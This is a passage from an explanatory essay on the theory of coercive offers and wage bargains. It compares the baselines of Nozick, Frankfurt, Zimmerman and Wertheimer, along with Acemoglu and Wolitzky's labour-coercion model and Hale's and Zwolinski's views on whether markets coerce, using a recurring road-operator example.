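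cost of one more unit of coercion = *a*.

The last unit of coercion is worth 0.5 to the employer if the worker succeeds half the time, and 0.9 if she succeeds nine times in ten. So an employer who wants more effort also coerces more.

Employers therefore use more coercion on workers whose alternatives were already poor, even though workers with good alternatives have more to lose. An employer can get a worker with poor alternatives to accept a demanding contract for less money. She works harder and succeeds more often, so coercing her saves more in wages. Employers also coerce more when their product sells at a higher price or when they are more productive, so a worker is worse off with a more productive employer.

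Coerced workers may still earn good money, because they work hard and often collect the wage for success. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this could explain why forced labourers sometimes receive incomes close to those of comparable free workers. A judge therefore can't infer from normal wages that the employer left the worker's fallback alone. In the model, coercion also always reduces the two parties' total welfare, because it is a costly way of moving resources from one to the other.

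Historians have long disagreed about whether a scarcity of workers leads to more forced labour or less. In 1970 Evsey Domar argued that scarcity encourages slavery and serfdom, because free workers would be expensive. Neo-Malthusian historians argued that scarcity after the Black Death helped to end serfdom in Europe, because serfs had better places to go. Robert Brenner objected that in eastern Europe forced labour grew as the population fell. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, scarcity encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, and discourages it by improving their outside options. They think the first effect was probably stronger in eastern Europe.

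Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a more direct test, whose results they describe as consistent with the price effect. In it, Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman studied changes in the demand for labour in nineteenth-century Britain under the Master and Servant Acts, which let employers prosecute workers for breaking their contracts. The model's more surprising claim, about workers with poor alternatives, lacks similar support.

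### Using the state to lower the fallback

Employers can also act together to have the state worsen workers' fallback. Colonial governments in Africa did this with hut and poll taxes. A family that lived off its own land now needed cash every year, and for many men the obvious way to get it was to work on a settler's farm or in a mine.

The Cape Colony passed the Glen Grey Act in 1894, when Cecil Rhodes was prime minister. Its purpose, to push African men to work outside their district, was unusually plain. It imposed a labour tax of ten shillings a year on African men in the district who were fit to work and did not hold land under certain titles. A man was exempt for the year if he had worked outside the district for at least three of the previous twelve months, and exempt for good after three years of such work in total. The tax lowered the value of staying at home without any employer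 having to threaten anyone.

Historians disagree about how much taxation contributed to the later growth in wage labour. Colonial governments were also pushing people off farms by taking land, and the mines offered wages that some men wanted anyway. Households that could sell crops or cattle could pay a tax without sending anyone out to work.

### Rivals, exit and the risk of refusal

A rival can eliminate the gain. If a second official could put a budget on the ballot, he could beat a proposal of 160 with one of 150, and someone else could beat that with 140. The bidding would end at 100 however low the fallback was, so nobody would gain by lowering it. In the road example, if a neighbour let the resident cross his land at a cost to her of 10, the barrier would take her only from 100 to 90. She would then refuse any task that cost her 15, and the operator would have wasted his 5.

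Rivals are often slow to appear. Romer and Rosenthal note that voters who want low spending would gain from breaking the setter's monopoly but may find it expensive to organize, and they leave open how much power he would keep. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that employers do not bid against each other for workers. They justify this assumption by noting that lords tied serfs to the land and many slaves were captives.

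Nor does it help a worker much to leave if the next employer is just as bad. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model her outside option is

*ū* = *ũ* − [*γ*/(1 − *γ*)] × *G*,

where *ũ* is the wage in the free sector, *γ* is the chance that a worker who escapes ends up with another coercive employer, and *G* is the average level of coercion. If *γ* is 0.5, each unit of average coercion takes one unit off every worker's outside option. If *γ* is 0.8, it takes off four. A nearby city where runaways can find ordinary work lowers *γ* and raises *ũ*. The prospect of leaving also affects what workers learn, since they have reason to invest too much in skills they could use elsewhere and too little in skills that only their present employer values.

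The proposer's own preferences can also limit how far he worsens the fallback. A proposer who wants spending of 130 and no more has no reason to push the fallback below 70.

He also has to live with the fallback if the recipient refuses. Suppose he always proposes 200 − *r* and she accepts with probability *q*, perhaps because he cannot be sure who will turn out to vote. On average he gets

*q*(200 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*r*.

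If he lowers *r* by one unit, he gains one unit when she accepts and loses one when she refuses. If *q* stays the same, he gains on average only if she accepts more than half the time, even before subtracting what he gives up to lower it. Oregon's setters were in a stronger position than this proposer, because 69 of the 111 districts passed their first budget and the others could hold another vote before they had to accept the fallback.

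## Compare with what would have happened without the proposer

A judge can compare the recipient's position with the one she would have had without the proposer. The aim is to distinguish Oregon's voters, who would have faced the same low fallback under any school superintendent, from the resident behind the barrier, who faces hers only because of the operator. The judge has to find out what the proposer did and what would have happened otherwise, but doesn't need a view about anyone's rights.

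### Subtracting the proposal or everything the proposer did

In 1973 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that Nozick's baseline, the normal course of events, would turn a merchant's price rise into a threat, when it is only a poorer offer. He suggested using what the *Coercion* handout on Frankfurt calls the *subtraction baseline*, the situation the recipient would have been in if the proposer had not intervened. A butcher intervenes by selling beef. Without him, the customer would have her money and no beef, and she is in the same position if she refuses his higher price.

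This comparison works less well when the proposer says he will stop giving something. In *Coercive Offers*, Stevens imagines a parent who tells a child that she will get no pocket money if she keeps misbehaving. The child would also get no pocket money if the parent did nothing, so the comparison makes the parent's statement look like an offer. It also makes a magistrate's promise not to fine an offender if he pleads guilty look like a threat, because the offender would pay no fine if the magistrate did nothing.

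Frankfurt therefore allowed that withholding a benefit can be a threat when the proposer has the recipient in his power. This requires that the recipient can't get the benefit elsewhere, that she needs it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and that the proposer demands an unfair or improper price. Stevens accepts the first condition but rejects the other two. A debtor who won't repay a million dollars unless his creditor does something for him is threatening her, even if she doesn't need the money. An employer who tells an embezzler to stop stealing or lose her job is also threatening her, although he asks nothing unfair. The third condition raises a further problem for a judge who wants to rely on facts alone, because she would first have to decide what price was fair.

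The judge also has to decide how much of what the operator did to subtract. If she subtracts only his April proposal in the blocked-access case, the barrier is still there, so the proposal remains an offer. If she subtracts everything he did, the barrier goes too and the resident has 100. The resident is then 40 short of that if she refuses and 30 short if she accepts both offers. The operator gains nothing by waiting between the barrier and the sale, because the judge subtracts the barrier however long ago he put it up.

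Removing one person's conduct may not be enough. Suppose two operators had each put a barrier across the same track. If either operator had not done so, the other's barrier would still leave the resident at 60, so each could truthfully claim that she would be no better off without him. If neither had done so, she would have 100. Philosophers describe this as a choice between subtracting an act-token (one particular act) and an act-type (every act of that kind).

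Nozick preferred to subtract the token in the case of punishment. Suppose an official says, "If you do that, I will punish you." If we imagine away only this punishment, the proposal is a threat, as it should be. If we imagine away all punishment, nobody knows what the world would be like, and it might be so bad that the proposal would count as an offer. Zimmerman points out that this uncertainty is Nozick's only objection to subtracting the type, and sees no reason against it when we know what would follow. The two barriers are an easy case because anyone can work out what the track would be worth without them.

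### Zimmerman's two conditions

Zimmerman wanted to explain coercive offers without first deciding who had a right to what. He keeps the normally expected course of events as the baseline, so he grants that the slave owner who skips a beating in return for a task is making a genuine offer. He then looks for some other situation that the slave might have been in before the offer. On his account, an offer is coercive if and only if:

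- an alternative to the recipient's situation before the offer, which she would strongly prefer, is feasible when the proposer makes the offer;
- the proposer prevents her from having that alternative.

The feasibility condition excludes wishes that history, technology or the economy rules out. The slave would strongly prefer to be free, and he could be freed. A peasant in 1300 might have preferred to own a tractor, but nobody could have given him one.

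Zimmerman explains prevention with a story he owes to the philosopher Stephen Stich. A factory owner kidnaps a man from the mainland and abandons him on an island beach. The jobs in the factory are much worse than the ones the man could have had at home. The next day the kidnapper offers him one of these jobs and promises not to let him starve. The owner of the island's only other factory, where the jobs are equally bad, has nothing to do with the kidnapping. He notices the man, reaches him before the kidnapper does, and makes the same kind of proposal.

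Both owners make the man a genuine offer, because he would rather have a terrible job than starve, and Zimmerman is willing to say that both exploit him. But Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper coerces him, because the kidnapper put him in the position that made him exploitable. If a storm had washed the man ashore, he would have been just as unfree to look for work on the mainland. Zimmerman accepts this, but he is asking who coerced the man, and nobody would have coerced him if a storm had brought him there.

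Zimmerman's condition applies whenever the recipient would have had the better situation but for obstacles that the proposer put in her way, even if the proposer did not carry her off. This is why Zimmerman thinks a man coerces a boater if he secretly removes the boater's lifejacket and later names a price for rescuing him. Without the man, the boater would have had something to keep him afloat.

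The lifejacket also raises a question about timing. Zimmerman requires the alternative to be feasible "when the offer is made", but by then the lifejacket may be lying on the quay, where neither man can reach it. If "feasible" means that someone could still bring the alternative about, the boater no longer has one, and a proposer could avoid the charge by making the alternative impossible to restore. An operator who dug up the track and built houses on it would be in a better position than one who only put up a barrier. Zimmerman's verdict makes more sense if we ask what would have been feasible when the offer was made had the proposer not acted.

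The cornered penicillin market is a harder case. At the moment of sale, the man who bought up all the penicillin acts just as he would if an accident had destroyed everyone else's. In *More on Coercive Wage Offers*, his 1983 reply to a critic, Zimmerman concedes that under a monopoly he can no longer distinguish preventing someone from having a thing from not giving it to her. He therefore looks at how the monopoly arose. A seller who acquired the whole supply has prevented the patient from getting penicillin on her own, while one whose rivals lost their stocks is only exploiting her.

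Zimmerman also exempts a seller who received the whole supply as a gift. This exemption looks easy to abuse, because an ally could buy up the penicillin and give it to the seller. His 1983 wording may cover this arrangement, since it includes a proposer who prevents the alternative with others' cooperation.

### What the alternative would cost the proposer

A proposer can usually reply that he would have lost a lot by offering the better alternative. Zimmerman cannot accept this reply in every case, because a slave owner could still feasibly free his slaves even though he would lose a great deal by doing so. But Zimmerman also cannot ignore the proposer's losses altogether, since almost any offer would then look stingy compared with some ruinous one that the proposer could have made.

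Under his rule, the proposer's costs count against feasibility when the proposer is merely failing to give the recipient what she needs, but not when the proposer is actively preventing her from getting it. The open track is therefore still a feasible alternative even if the road operator would have to spend a fortune to remove his barrier. If the track had instead decayed and repairs would cost a fortune, a repaired track might not be a feasible alternative.

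This seems reasonable, but it means the two conditions are not independent. A judge has to decide whether the proposer is preventing something or just not providing it before she can decide what is feasible, so an error in the first decision affects both parts of the test.

### Wage offers

Zimmerman developed his account to settle a dispute about whether workers take jobs voluntarily. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson had argued that workers without capital have no choice but to sell their labour, and that "where there is no choice there is coercion". Nozick replied that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily, as long as everyone who limited her options acted voluntarily and within their rights.

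Zimmerman disagrees with both. He thinks a wage proposal is normally a genuine offer, since a worker with nothing else to live on is glad to get it, and that having no good alternative does not by itself show that anyone coerced her. But he also thinks the employers' rights do not settle whether the proposal is coercive. That depends on whether workers had a feasible and much better alternative, and whether employers kept them from it.

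Zimmerman supposes that the first generation of English mill workers had been better off in their villages before landowners enclosed the common land. He would call the mills' wage offers coercive as long as there were still villages to go back to and the capitalist class stopped people from returning. He also supposes that productivity later rose so much that some workers were better off than they would have been in a surviving village or under a premature attempt at socialism. In that case, their employers were not coercing them, at least when the comparison is with alternatives outside capitalism.

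There may have been a period in between when the villages had gone but wages were still low. If a feasible alternative requires a village to go back to, the coercion ended when the last village disappeared, even though the workers were no better off. This is the same problem as the lifejacket on the quay.

The comparison depends heavily on whether we subtract one employer's offer (the token) or the practice of offering the market wage (the type). In a perfectly competitive labour market, a worker who never received one employer's offer would get the same wage from another, so no single employer makes her worse off. Zimmerman's charge therefore holds only if we subtract the practice and some feasible system would serve workers much better. He does not claim to know whether such a system exists.

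When employers do keep workers from getting something better, Zimmerman thinks they mostly do it together, for example by breaking unions, lobbying for laws that weaken them, or resisting safety rules. An individual employer has a simpler defence. Lyons describes a working woman who pays her cleaner badly and points out that the cleaner could not get a better job elsewhere. Zimmerman thinks this answers the charge of coercion, because the employer is not keeping the cleaner from a higher wage.

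Zimmerman leaves one real example undecided. In Youngstown, Ohio, workers and local supporters tried to buy a steel plant that its owner had decided to liquidate. A study found the plan essentially viable, but they could not raise the capital. Zimmerman says the lenders' refusal might count either as preventing an alternative to ordinary wage labour or merely as failing to help create one.

Anderson's encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers* describes two theories that depend less on identifying someone to blame. Ann Cudd argues that the structure of capitalism can keep workers from a better alternative even if no employer intends it. G. A. Cohen argues that workers may be individually free to leave the working class but collectively unfree to do so, because there could never be enough ways out for all of them. In 1983 Zimmerman agreed that he had paid too little attention to cases like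 these, in which circumstances force people to accept an offer although no person or group coerces them. His test works only when there is someone whose conduct the judge can leave out of the comparison.

### Alexander's objection

Zimmerman was answering the legal philosopher Lawrence Alexander, who argued in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* that Zimmerman's conditions make every offer coercive. Suppose a university offers Alexander $10,000 a week to teach. He would strongly prefer to write cheques on the university's bank account, but it actively prevents him from doing so. The innocent factory owner on the island likewise prevents the castaway from seizing his factory.

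Alexander considers three ways to distinguish preventing someone from having something from merely not producing it, and thinks none of them saves Zimmerman's account. The first is the difference between acts and omissions, which doesn't help because the innocent owner also acts when he guards his safe. The second is moral rights, which would help because the owner is presumably entitled to guard his safe, but Zimmerman set out to do without them. The third is whether the recipient would have had the thing in a world without the proposer. If the factory's owner built it, the castaway would not have had it in that world, so by this test the owner is not preventing him from having it.

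Land is different, because it would exist without its present owner. If the innocent factory owner also held the island's only farmland, keeping the castaway off it would be coercive, because the castaway could have farmed it had the owner not existed. If the castaway held the land instead, his offers to the factory owner would be coercive. If they split it, each would coerce the other, as long as each strongly preferred to have it all. Alexander concludes that we should argue about whether the distribution of property is just and leave coercion out of it.

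In *Are Markets Coercive?*, Zwolinski (2026) makes a similar objection to the American lawyer Robert Hale, who held that property is coercive because the state enforces the owner's power to exclude others. Zwolinski argues that, by this reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who will die without it. Comparing the refusal with what would have happened if the person refusing did not exist gives a better answer here, since there would then be no kidney to donate.

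Zimmerman's reply to Alexander begins with strong preference. The recipient must compare the offer with *trying* to get something better, and the attempt may fail. If Alexander had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a million dollars of the university's money, the attempt would be worth $1,000 on average, much less than a week's pay. The better an offer is, the less likely any alternative is to be worth pursuing instead, so a proposer can weaken the charge against him by improving his terms.

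He also limits preventing to cases where the proposer stops the recipient from producing or obtaining the better situation by her own efforts or with other people's help. Stopping her from taking the proposer's own resources does not count. If the castaway starts building a boat from driftwood that belongs to nobody, and the innocent owner sends men to smash it, the owner becomes a coercer too. The same is true if he guesses the castaway's plan and quickly acquires all the wood.

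Zimmerman accepts something close to the test that compares an offer with a world without the proposer, but he makes an exception. Suppose a man plans to sell a factory he built, then refuses because the buyers turn out to be workers who want to run it as a cooperative. He hopes to discourage others from escaping wage labour this way. The factory would not exist without him, yet Zimmerman says he is preventing the workers from having it, because in the normal course of events he would have sold it. Zimmerman compares this with starving an infant, which is killing it and not merely letting it die, since people normally feed infants.

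The exception is plausible, but it relies again on the normal course of events, with the same difficulties. An owner who announced ten years earlier that he never sells to cooperatives could say that his refusal was normal for him. The distinction between preventing and not helping then depends partly on the proposer's habits, which he can change in advance.

### If the earlier act does the coercing

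One could accept Zimmerman's facts and still say that the coercion lies in the earlier obstruction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests. On this view, the kidnapper coerces the castaway by taking him to the island, and the kidnapper's job offer the next day is merely exploitative.

Judging the two steps separately would still be a mistake. A judge who dealt only with the barrier might order the operator to remove it but leave the resident bound to perform both tasks. To release her, the judge needs a reason to connect her promises with the barrier. Zimmerman's account provides one, because it treats keeping her off the track as part of what is wrong with the offer. It also covers someone who buys the barrier from the operator and then sells the access, since he too is keeping her off the track.

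Whichever label the judge prefers, she still has to establish what would have happened without the proposer, and this gets harder the longer he has been involved. Suppose the operator in the dependence case had run his free shuttle for fifteen years. Without it, the council might have started a bus, a neighbour might have sold lifts, or the resident might have moved closer to town. Each possibility gives a different baseline, and the operator has an interest in the judge choosing the one that leaves the resident worst off.

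The judge may not need an exact answer. If the resident's life without the operator would plausibly have been worth between 90 and 115, her fallback of 80 is below the whole range, so refusing leaves her worse off than if he had never come. Accepting gives her 110, which is within the range, so the judge cannot tell whether she has gained from the relationship as a whole.

### The five cases

The table shows the resident's welfare if she refuses and under the two kinds of subtraction, followed by the result on Zimmerman's conditions.

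| Case | If she refuses | Without the proposals | Without anything the operator did | Coercive for Zimmerman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked access | 60 | 60 | 100 | yes |
| Ended favour | 60 | 60 | 60, as there would be no link road | unclear |
| Neglect | 60 | 60 | 60 | no |
| Dependence | 80 | 140, or 80 if he stopped the shuttle first | 100 | probably not |
| Cost-saving | 60 | 60 | depends on who built the road | depends on who built the road |

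The comparison works most clearly in the blocked access case. The open track is feasible, the resident strongly prefers it, and she would be using it if the operator had not put up his barrier. The verdict stays the same if he first persuades the council to sell him the track, because the judge does not consider who owns it. In this case, a purely factual test has an advantage over one that relies on legal rights.

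The ended favour is a hard case because the operator built the link road. Without him the resident would never have had it, so by closing it he only stops giving her something. Zimmerman's exception for the factory sale supports the opposite conclusion, since the operator would presumably have kept the road open if he had not hoped to sell access. But that exception covers exchanges the proposer would normally have made, and the resident was paying nothing. Zimmerman would have to extend it to favours, and then anyone who stopped doing a regular favour in order to charge for it might count as a coercer.

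In the cost-saving case, the answer depends on whether the operator built the road or bought one that would have stayed open without him, which hardly seems relevant. If he built it, closing it only means he stops providing it, and the 10 he saves counts against feasibility. If he bought it, closing it counts as prevention, and the 10 is left out of the calculation. He would then be coercing the resident just as the man with the barrier does, even though he closed the road to save money. Zimmerman suspected from a case about two prosecutors that the proposer's intention sometimes matters, but he left it out of his conditions.

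The methods give different results in Dependence. If we subtract only the proposal, it is a threat unless the operator has already stopped the shuttle. If we subtract everything he did, the baseline is 100, so refusing leaves the resident 20 worse off, however long he waited. Zimmerman counts an offer as coercive only if the recipient strongly prefers an alternative both to her situation before the proposal and to the one the proposal puts her in. The resident gets 110 by accepting, so she would not prefer that the operator had never come. She would prefer the free shuttle, but that was his to give, and he did nothing to stop her from keeping her own transport.

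Under this comparison, neglect does not count against the operator, because the track would have decayed without him too. He is in the same position as someone who comes across a drowning swimmer and names a price for a rescue. Zimmerman allows that failing to help may be as culpable as doing harm, but he would call the operator's offers exploitative at most. The verdict would change if the resident and her neighbours had tried to mend the track themselves and the operator had driven them off, since he would then be doing what the factory owner did when he had the boat smashed. A judge should therefore find out whether the resident was free to repair the track without him.

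## Compare with what the recipient was entitled to

Most people judging the neglect case would want to know whether it was the operator's job to maintain the track. If it was, he is charging the resident for something he already owed her. Comparing the resident's position with what she was entitled to takes this duty into account, whereas asking only what would have happened without the operator leaves it out, because the track would have decayed either way.

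### Wertheimer's test

The best-known version of this comparison comes from *Coercion* (1987), a book by the American political philosopher Alan Wertheimer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a proposal is coercive if:

- refusing would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means that the proposer would violate her rights;
- she has no reasonable choice except to give in.

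The first condition identifies threats, and the second excludes threats too trivial to matter. Both require moral judgment. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but we might not say the same if they were told to commit murder.

Two examples from *Remarks on Coercion and Exploitation* (Wertheimer, 1997) show that having no reasonable choice but to accept a proposal doesn't by itself make the proposal a threat. In the first, a man proposes to break a shopkeeper's windows unless she hires him to collect her garbage for an exorbitant fee. She has a right to unbroken windows, so he is threatening her. In the second, the owner of the patent on AZT, a drug that offers some help to people with AIDS, proposes to sell a patient a year's supply for $8,000. She may have no reasonable choice but to pay. However, he is threatening her only if he owes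 her the drug for less, and we can't tell that from how badly she needs it.

Vinit Haksar and Mitchell Berman reach similar verdicts without a baseline. They ask whether it would be wrong for the proposer to do what he says he will do if the recipient refuses. If it would, threatening to do it is also wrong. Berman offers this as an account of wrongful coercion only. Philosophers call it the inheritance view, because the threat inherits its wrongness from the threatened act.

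The operator has no right to leave his barrier across a public track if the resident refuses, even though he might describe this as doing nothing. In Japa Pallikkathayil's version of the comparison, we ask whether a proposal has force only because the proposer would do something that the recipient should be able to veto. The resident should be able to veto a barrier on the public track, but not one on the operator's own road.

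Whether an act is permissible does not seem to settle whether threatening it is permissible. Some people think a state may threaten nuclear retaliation even though retaliating would be wrong. And a blackmailer may have the right to reveal what he knows, yet it can still be wrong for him to demand money for his silence. Blackmail matters more here because the operator in the ended-favour case also threatens only what he is free to do. Stephen White suggests that a blackmailer wrongs his victim by making her responsible for preventing something that should not be her responsibility. It is unclear whether this applies to someone who starts charging for a favour, since every seller leaves it to the buyer to decide whether she gets the goods.

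### Why violating a right does not lower the baseline

Let *E* be the recipient's welfare if the proposer gave her everything he owes her, and let *R* be her welfare if she refuses his proposal. He is threatening her when *R* < *E*. In the blocked-access case, the barrier lowers *R* from 100 to 60 but leaves *E* at 100, because violating someone's right does not cancel it. The gap between *E* and *R* therefore grows by as much as the operator takes from her.

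The table compares this with the baselines that he can move by waiting.

| When he names his terms | Her situation just before | What normally happens | What she has a right to |
|---|---|---|---|
| before he puts up the barrier | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| one month afterwards | 60 | unclear | 100 |
| ten years afterwards | 60 | 60 | 100 |

The second offer is a threat too. By then the resident has 65 if she refuses, which is 35 less than she has a right to, and the 5 she gained from the first offer doesn't change this. If the operator also owes her compensation for lost access, waiting makes his position worse, because after six months he would owe her 240.

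This comparison also closes the gap that Zimmerman's feasibility condition left. An operator who has built houses on the track still owes the resident something for it, even if nobody can restore the track. Similarly, Lyons's debtor gains nothing when his creditor gives up hope of repayment, because the creditor still has a right to the money.

This comparison also helps with the two operators who each put a barrier across the same track and could each claim that his own barrier makes no difference. Each has a duty to remove his barrier whatever the other does, so the judge can ask whether each operator is violating the resident's rights.

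### Worsening the fallback without violating a right

A proposer who expects a judge to use this test can get around it by withdrawing only what he was free to withdraw. In the ended-favour case, the operator never owed the resident the use of his link road. Closing it lowers her fallback to 60, but 60 is all he owes her, so her fallback still matches what she was entitled to. The drug supplier who stops selling for a few weeks does the same. Although the addict may have no reasonable choice except to accept the new terms, Wertheimer's test requires both conditions, and the first one fails.

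The operator can also change what he owes. Suppose the track crosses his land and the resident has a private right of way over it that she can sign away. While his free shuttle is running, he offers her 5 a month to give up this right. The shuttle takes her everywhere the track did, so she agrees. A year later he stops the shuttle, blocks the track and offers to sell her access, all of which her contract allows. The judge could also apply the test to the waiver, but refusing it would have left her with everything she had a right to, so his offer was an ordinary one. Each step passes the test, but she ends up paying for access she used to have by right.

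Rules and customs can be manipulated in the same way. An employer who controls the staff handbook can reclassify a bonus as discretionary, wait until new contracts refer to the new handbook, and then ask for unpaid weekend work in return for the bonus. A dictator does the same to a whole country by turning liberties into privileges.

One remedy is to determine the recipient's rights from the rules as they stood before the proposer helped change them. If the operator persuaded the council to sell him the public track, the judge would use the earlier rule, under which the track was open to everyone. This works well when the proposer sought the change to sell access. But companies and citizens often campaign for new laws that turn out to be good, and we wouldn't want to ignore every law whose supporters benefited from it. The judge would have to look at how the council made its decision and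 whether the people who lost access to the track were compensated.

The parties may also disagree about who has a right to what. Suppose an old map leads the operator to believe sincerely that the track is his. He thinks *E* is 60 and the resident thinks it is 100, though both apply the test correctly. A court can settle who owns a track, but it can't as easily settle whether an AIDS patient has a moral right to cheaper medicine. Wertheimer argues that a moral question isn't necessarily subjective or vague. He may be right, but people can agree that the question has an answer and still disagree about what it is.

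People disagree much less about legal rights than about moral rights, but a powerful proposer can get legal rights changed more easily. Anyone who uses entitlement as the baseline has to accept one of these weaknesses or a mixture of both.

### A car taken from its owner and from a thief

The two stolen cars that an editor described to Zimmerman are the best evidence for using rights to set the baseline at all. In both cases, a man loses a car that he has driven for years and needs for his living, and whoever took it offers to return it if he does a task. The first man had bought his car, while the second had stolen his from the person who now takes it back, who has many others.

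A judge who looks only at what normally happens has to treat the two drivers alike, since each had used a car for years. So does a judge who applies Zimmerman's prevention condition, because in both cases the proposer took the driver out of a situation he strongly preferred. On Wertheimer's test, only the first driver faces a threat, because the second had no right to the car and so is no worse off without it than he ought to be.

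Zimmerman is unsure whether the second offer is coercive. He argues that even if it is not, this would not refute his account, because some intuitions, though not too many, may have to give way to a theory that better explains why coercion is wrong. This is a reasonable reply about one awkward example, but the difference between taking someone's property and taking back one's own is central to how most people judge such offers, so giving up that intuition would be a large concession.

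The second case may also be unclear for reasons that have nothing to do with coercion. The driver can't earn a living without the car, and the owner has plenty of others. Someone might think the owner ought to let him keep it, or at least lend it to him, in which case the driver is worse off than he ought to be. If the owner had only one car and needed it for his own work, fewer people would hesitate.

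### Zimmerman's objection about explanation

Zimmerman thinks a test based on rights gives a mistaken explanation of why coercion is wrong. In his view, coercion is normally wrong because it undermines freedom, and he sketches two accounts of why that is wrong. A utilitarian would say that the coercer frustrates the victim's desire to stay in the situation she was in before the threat. A Kantian would say that he uses her preferences merely as a means to his own ends and ignores her capacity to set her own. Neither explanation depends on what she had a right to. On Nozick's account, the slave owner's proposal is wrong because he attaches a condition to something he should give unconditionally. Zimmerman agrees that the owner breaks this obligation, but that is a different wrong from taking away someone's freedom.

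Zimmerman compares this with a dispute about a drunkard who falls face down in a puddle while a bystander does nothing. Eric D'Arcy held that an event is a consequence of someone's inaction only if people ordinarily act in such cases, or ought to. John Harris replied that D'Arcy has the order backwards, because the bystander's duty comes from the fact that the drunkard will die unless someone helps him.

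The objection becomes a charge of circularity when people use coercion to show that something is unjust. Suppose we say that enclosing the common land was unjust because landowners coerced the villagers. If enclosure counts as coercion only because it violated the villagers' rights, we have assumed what we wanted to prove. Zimmerman notes that socialists and defenders of capitalism both believed that coercive wage bargains would count against capitalism. On a moralized account, they would first have to decide whether capitalism is just, and Zimmerman asks "at that point who would care" whether it is also coercive.

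Wertheimer accepts that the moral argument has to come from somewhere other than the concept of coercion. He is interested in coercion because valid consent changes what people may do and what they owe each other. For example, a medical procedure would be battery without the patient's consent. A judge could define coercion by facts alone, such as the recipient's state of mind, but that would only postpone the moral argument. She would still need one to decide whether coercion of that kind releases the recipient from a promise.

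Wertheimer illustrates this with an example from Harry Frankfurt. Police threaten to beat a prisoner, who confesses and incriminates his accomplices. A court may throw out the confession because the police coerced it, but the accomplices may not accept the threat as an excuse for betraying them. Wertheimer thinks we have to ask separately what pressure is enough to exclude a confession and what pressure is enough to excuse a betrayal, and that it is useless to ask whether the prisoner was really coerced.

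This seems a good answer for a judge who has to decide whether the resident must perform her tasks. It is less useful to someone who wants to cite coercion as evidence that an arrangement is unjust, because they need a description that doesn't assume whether the arrangement is just.

Zimmerman can also explain some of Wertheimer's examples without putting morality into the definition of coercion. People who act under a threat find it easier to plead duress for a lie than for a killing. Wertheimer would say the killer had a reasonable choice, while Zimmerman would say the liar and the killer were both coerced, but the killer had a much stronger obligation to resist.

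Moralized accounts also have trouble with justified coercion. If a court tells a thief to return a car or go to prison, he has no right to keep both the car and his freedom, so on Wertheimer's first condition the court isn't threatening him. Most people would say that the court is coercing him and is right to do so. Michael Garnett suggests that we use the concept of coercion both to identify wrongs between people and to describe being subject to someone else's will, which is bad for a person. The thief is subject to the court's will, but no one wrongs him.

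### Injustice in the background

Critics also charge that a test based on rights takes the existing distribution of property for granted. Wertheimer, quoted in Catherine Kemp's notes on his work, responds by separating the injustice of someone's background conditions from her baseline with respect to a particular proposer. If her suffering comes from social injustice, a proposer who bears no special responsibility for causing or relieving it may treat it as a misfortune. Wertheimer therefore assumes that other people, or society as a whole, are answerable for the background conditions, but he does not have to assume that those conditions are just.

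In his example, a man enlists in the army because he has no decent civilian career. A private employer who offered the man the same pay and conditions could say that he had not caused the lack of careers. The army could not say this as easily if the government that runs it also caused the shortage. The judge therefore has to look at what the proposer did earlier to find the baseline, even when the proposer now offers only what he has a right to offer.

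Robert Hale makes a more radical argument in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), which is that property itself coerces. He held that an owner who refuses to share his property restricts what other people can do, with the state's force behind him, while defenders of laissez-faire believed the owner was only declining to help. Hale concluded that any market built on property is coercive too. Samuels (1973), in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, describes Hale's economy as "a system of mutual coercion". It is mutual because workers can withhold their labour just as owners can withhold their property.

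On Wertheimer's test, the operator in the ended-favour case closes his own road and takes nothing that belongs to the resident. Hale would point out that the resident could still drive along it if the law did not stop her. Her fallback is 60 partly because the state enforces the operator's ownership, so a judge who uses that ownership to define the baseline has already accepted the power under judgment.

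Matt Zwolinski's *Are Markets Coercive?* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*) rejects both Hale's conclusion and the libertarian one. He argues that if voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition, calling it non-coercive gives anyone who doesn't already accept the underlying rights no reason to approve of it. Libertarians who define it this way also can't use coercion to explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly, since neither violates anyone's rights. But if every property right coerces, as Hale holds, we can't use coercion to pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism.

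Zwolinski would identify coercion by the facts and then weigh how much it matters morally. He thinks markets do coerce, but that this coercion should rarely worry us in a competitive market with a decent safety net, because people have alternatives, their vital interests are safe and no one holds much power. Company towns and employers without competitors are more worrying.

This would change the judgment of the ended-favour case. Closing the operator's road is a serious matter, even though he owns it, if it is the resident's only practical way to work, but it matters much less if a neighbour would let her cross his land for 10 a month. A proposer who closed off her alternatives would make his coercion more serious under this approach, but less serious if a judge started from the situation just before the proposal.

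But weighing gives the judge no definite point at which to void an agreement, and it gives the same result whether the operator caused the recipient's lack of alternatives or merely found it. The factual definition also has a problem. A reader commenting on Zwolinski's summary quoted the article as limiting coercion to restrictions imposed through "institutionally backed power", and objected that this excludes the ordinary bandit, who has no institution behind him. Taken literally, the definition would also exclude the operator who barricades a public track without legal authority.

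### Rights that do not come from the state

Those who defend an entitlement baseline can reply to Hale that some rights exist before any state enforces them. The same reply works against a proposer who rewrites the law, because rewriting it would not remove those rights. Thomas Hobbes would reject the reply, because he thought there was no property, and nothing unjust, until a power existed that could compel people to keep their agreements. On his view, a ruler who changes property law changes what people are entitled to.

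John Locke thought that people own what they create by their labour, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The encyclopedia treats this condition as a baseline for judging coercive arrangements, since it seems to prevent the state from enforcing property rules that leave others unable to survive. Immanuel Kant held the intermediate view that people can acquire things without a state, but their claims remain provisional until public law secures them.

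This reply gets some support from Zwolinski's objection that Hale's argument would apply equally to a person who keeps both kidneys. Few people believe we have a right to our organs only because a legislature gave it to us. The same seems true of a right not to be beaten or enslaved, so the slave owner and the dictator could not lower the baseline by passing a law.

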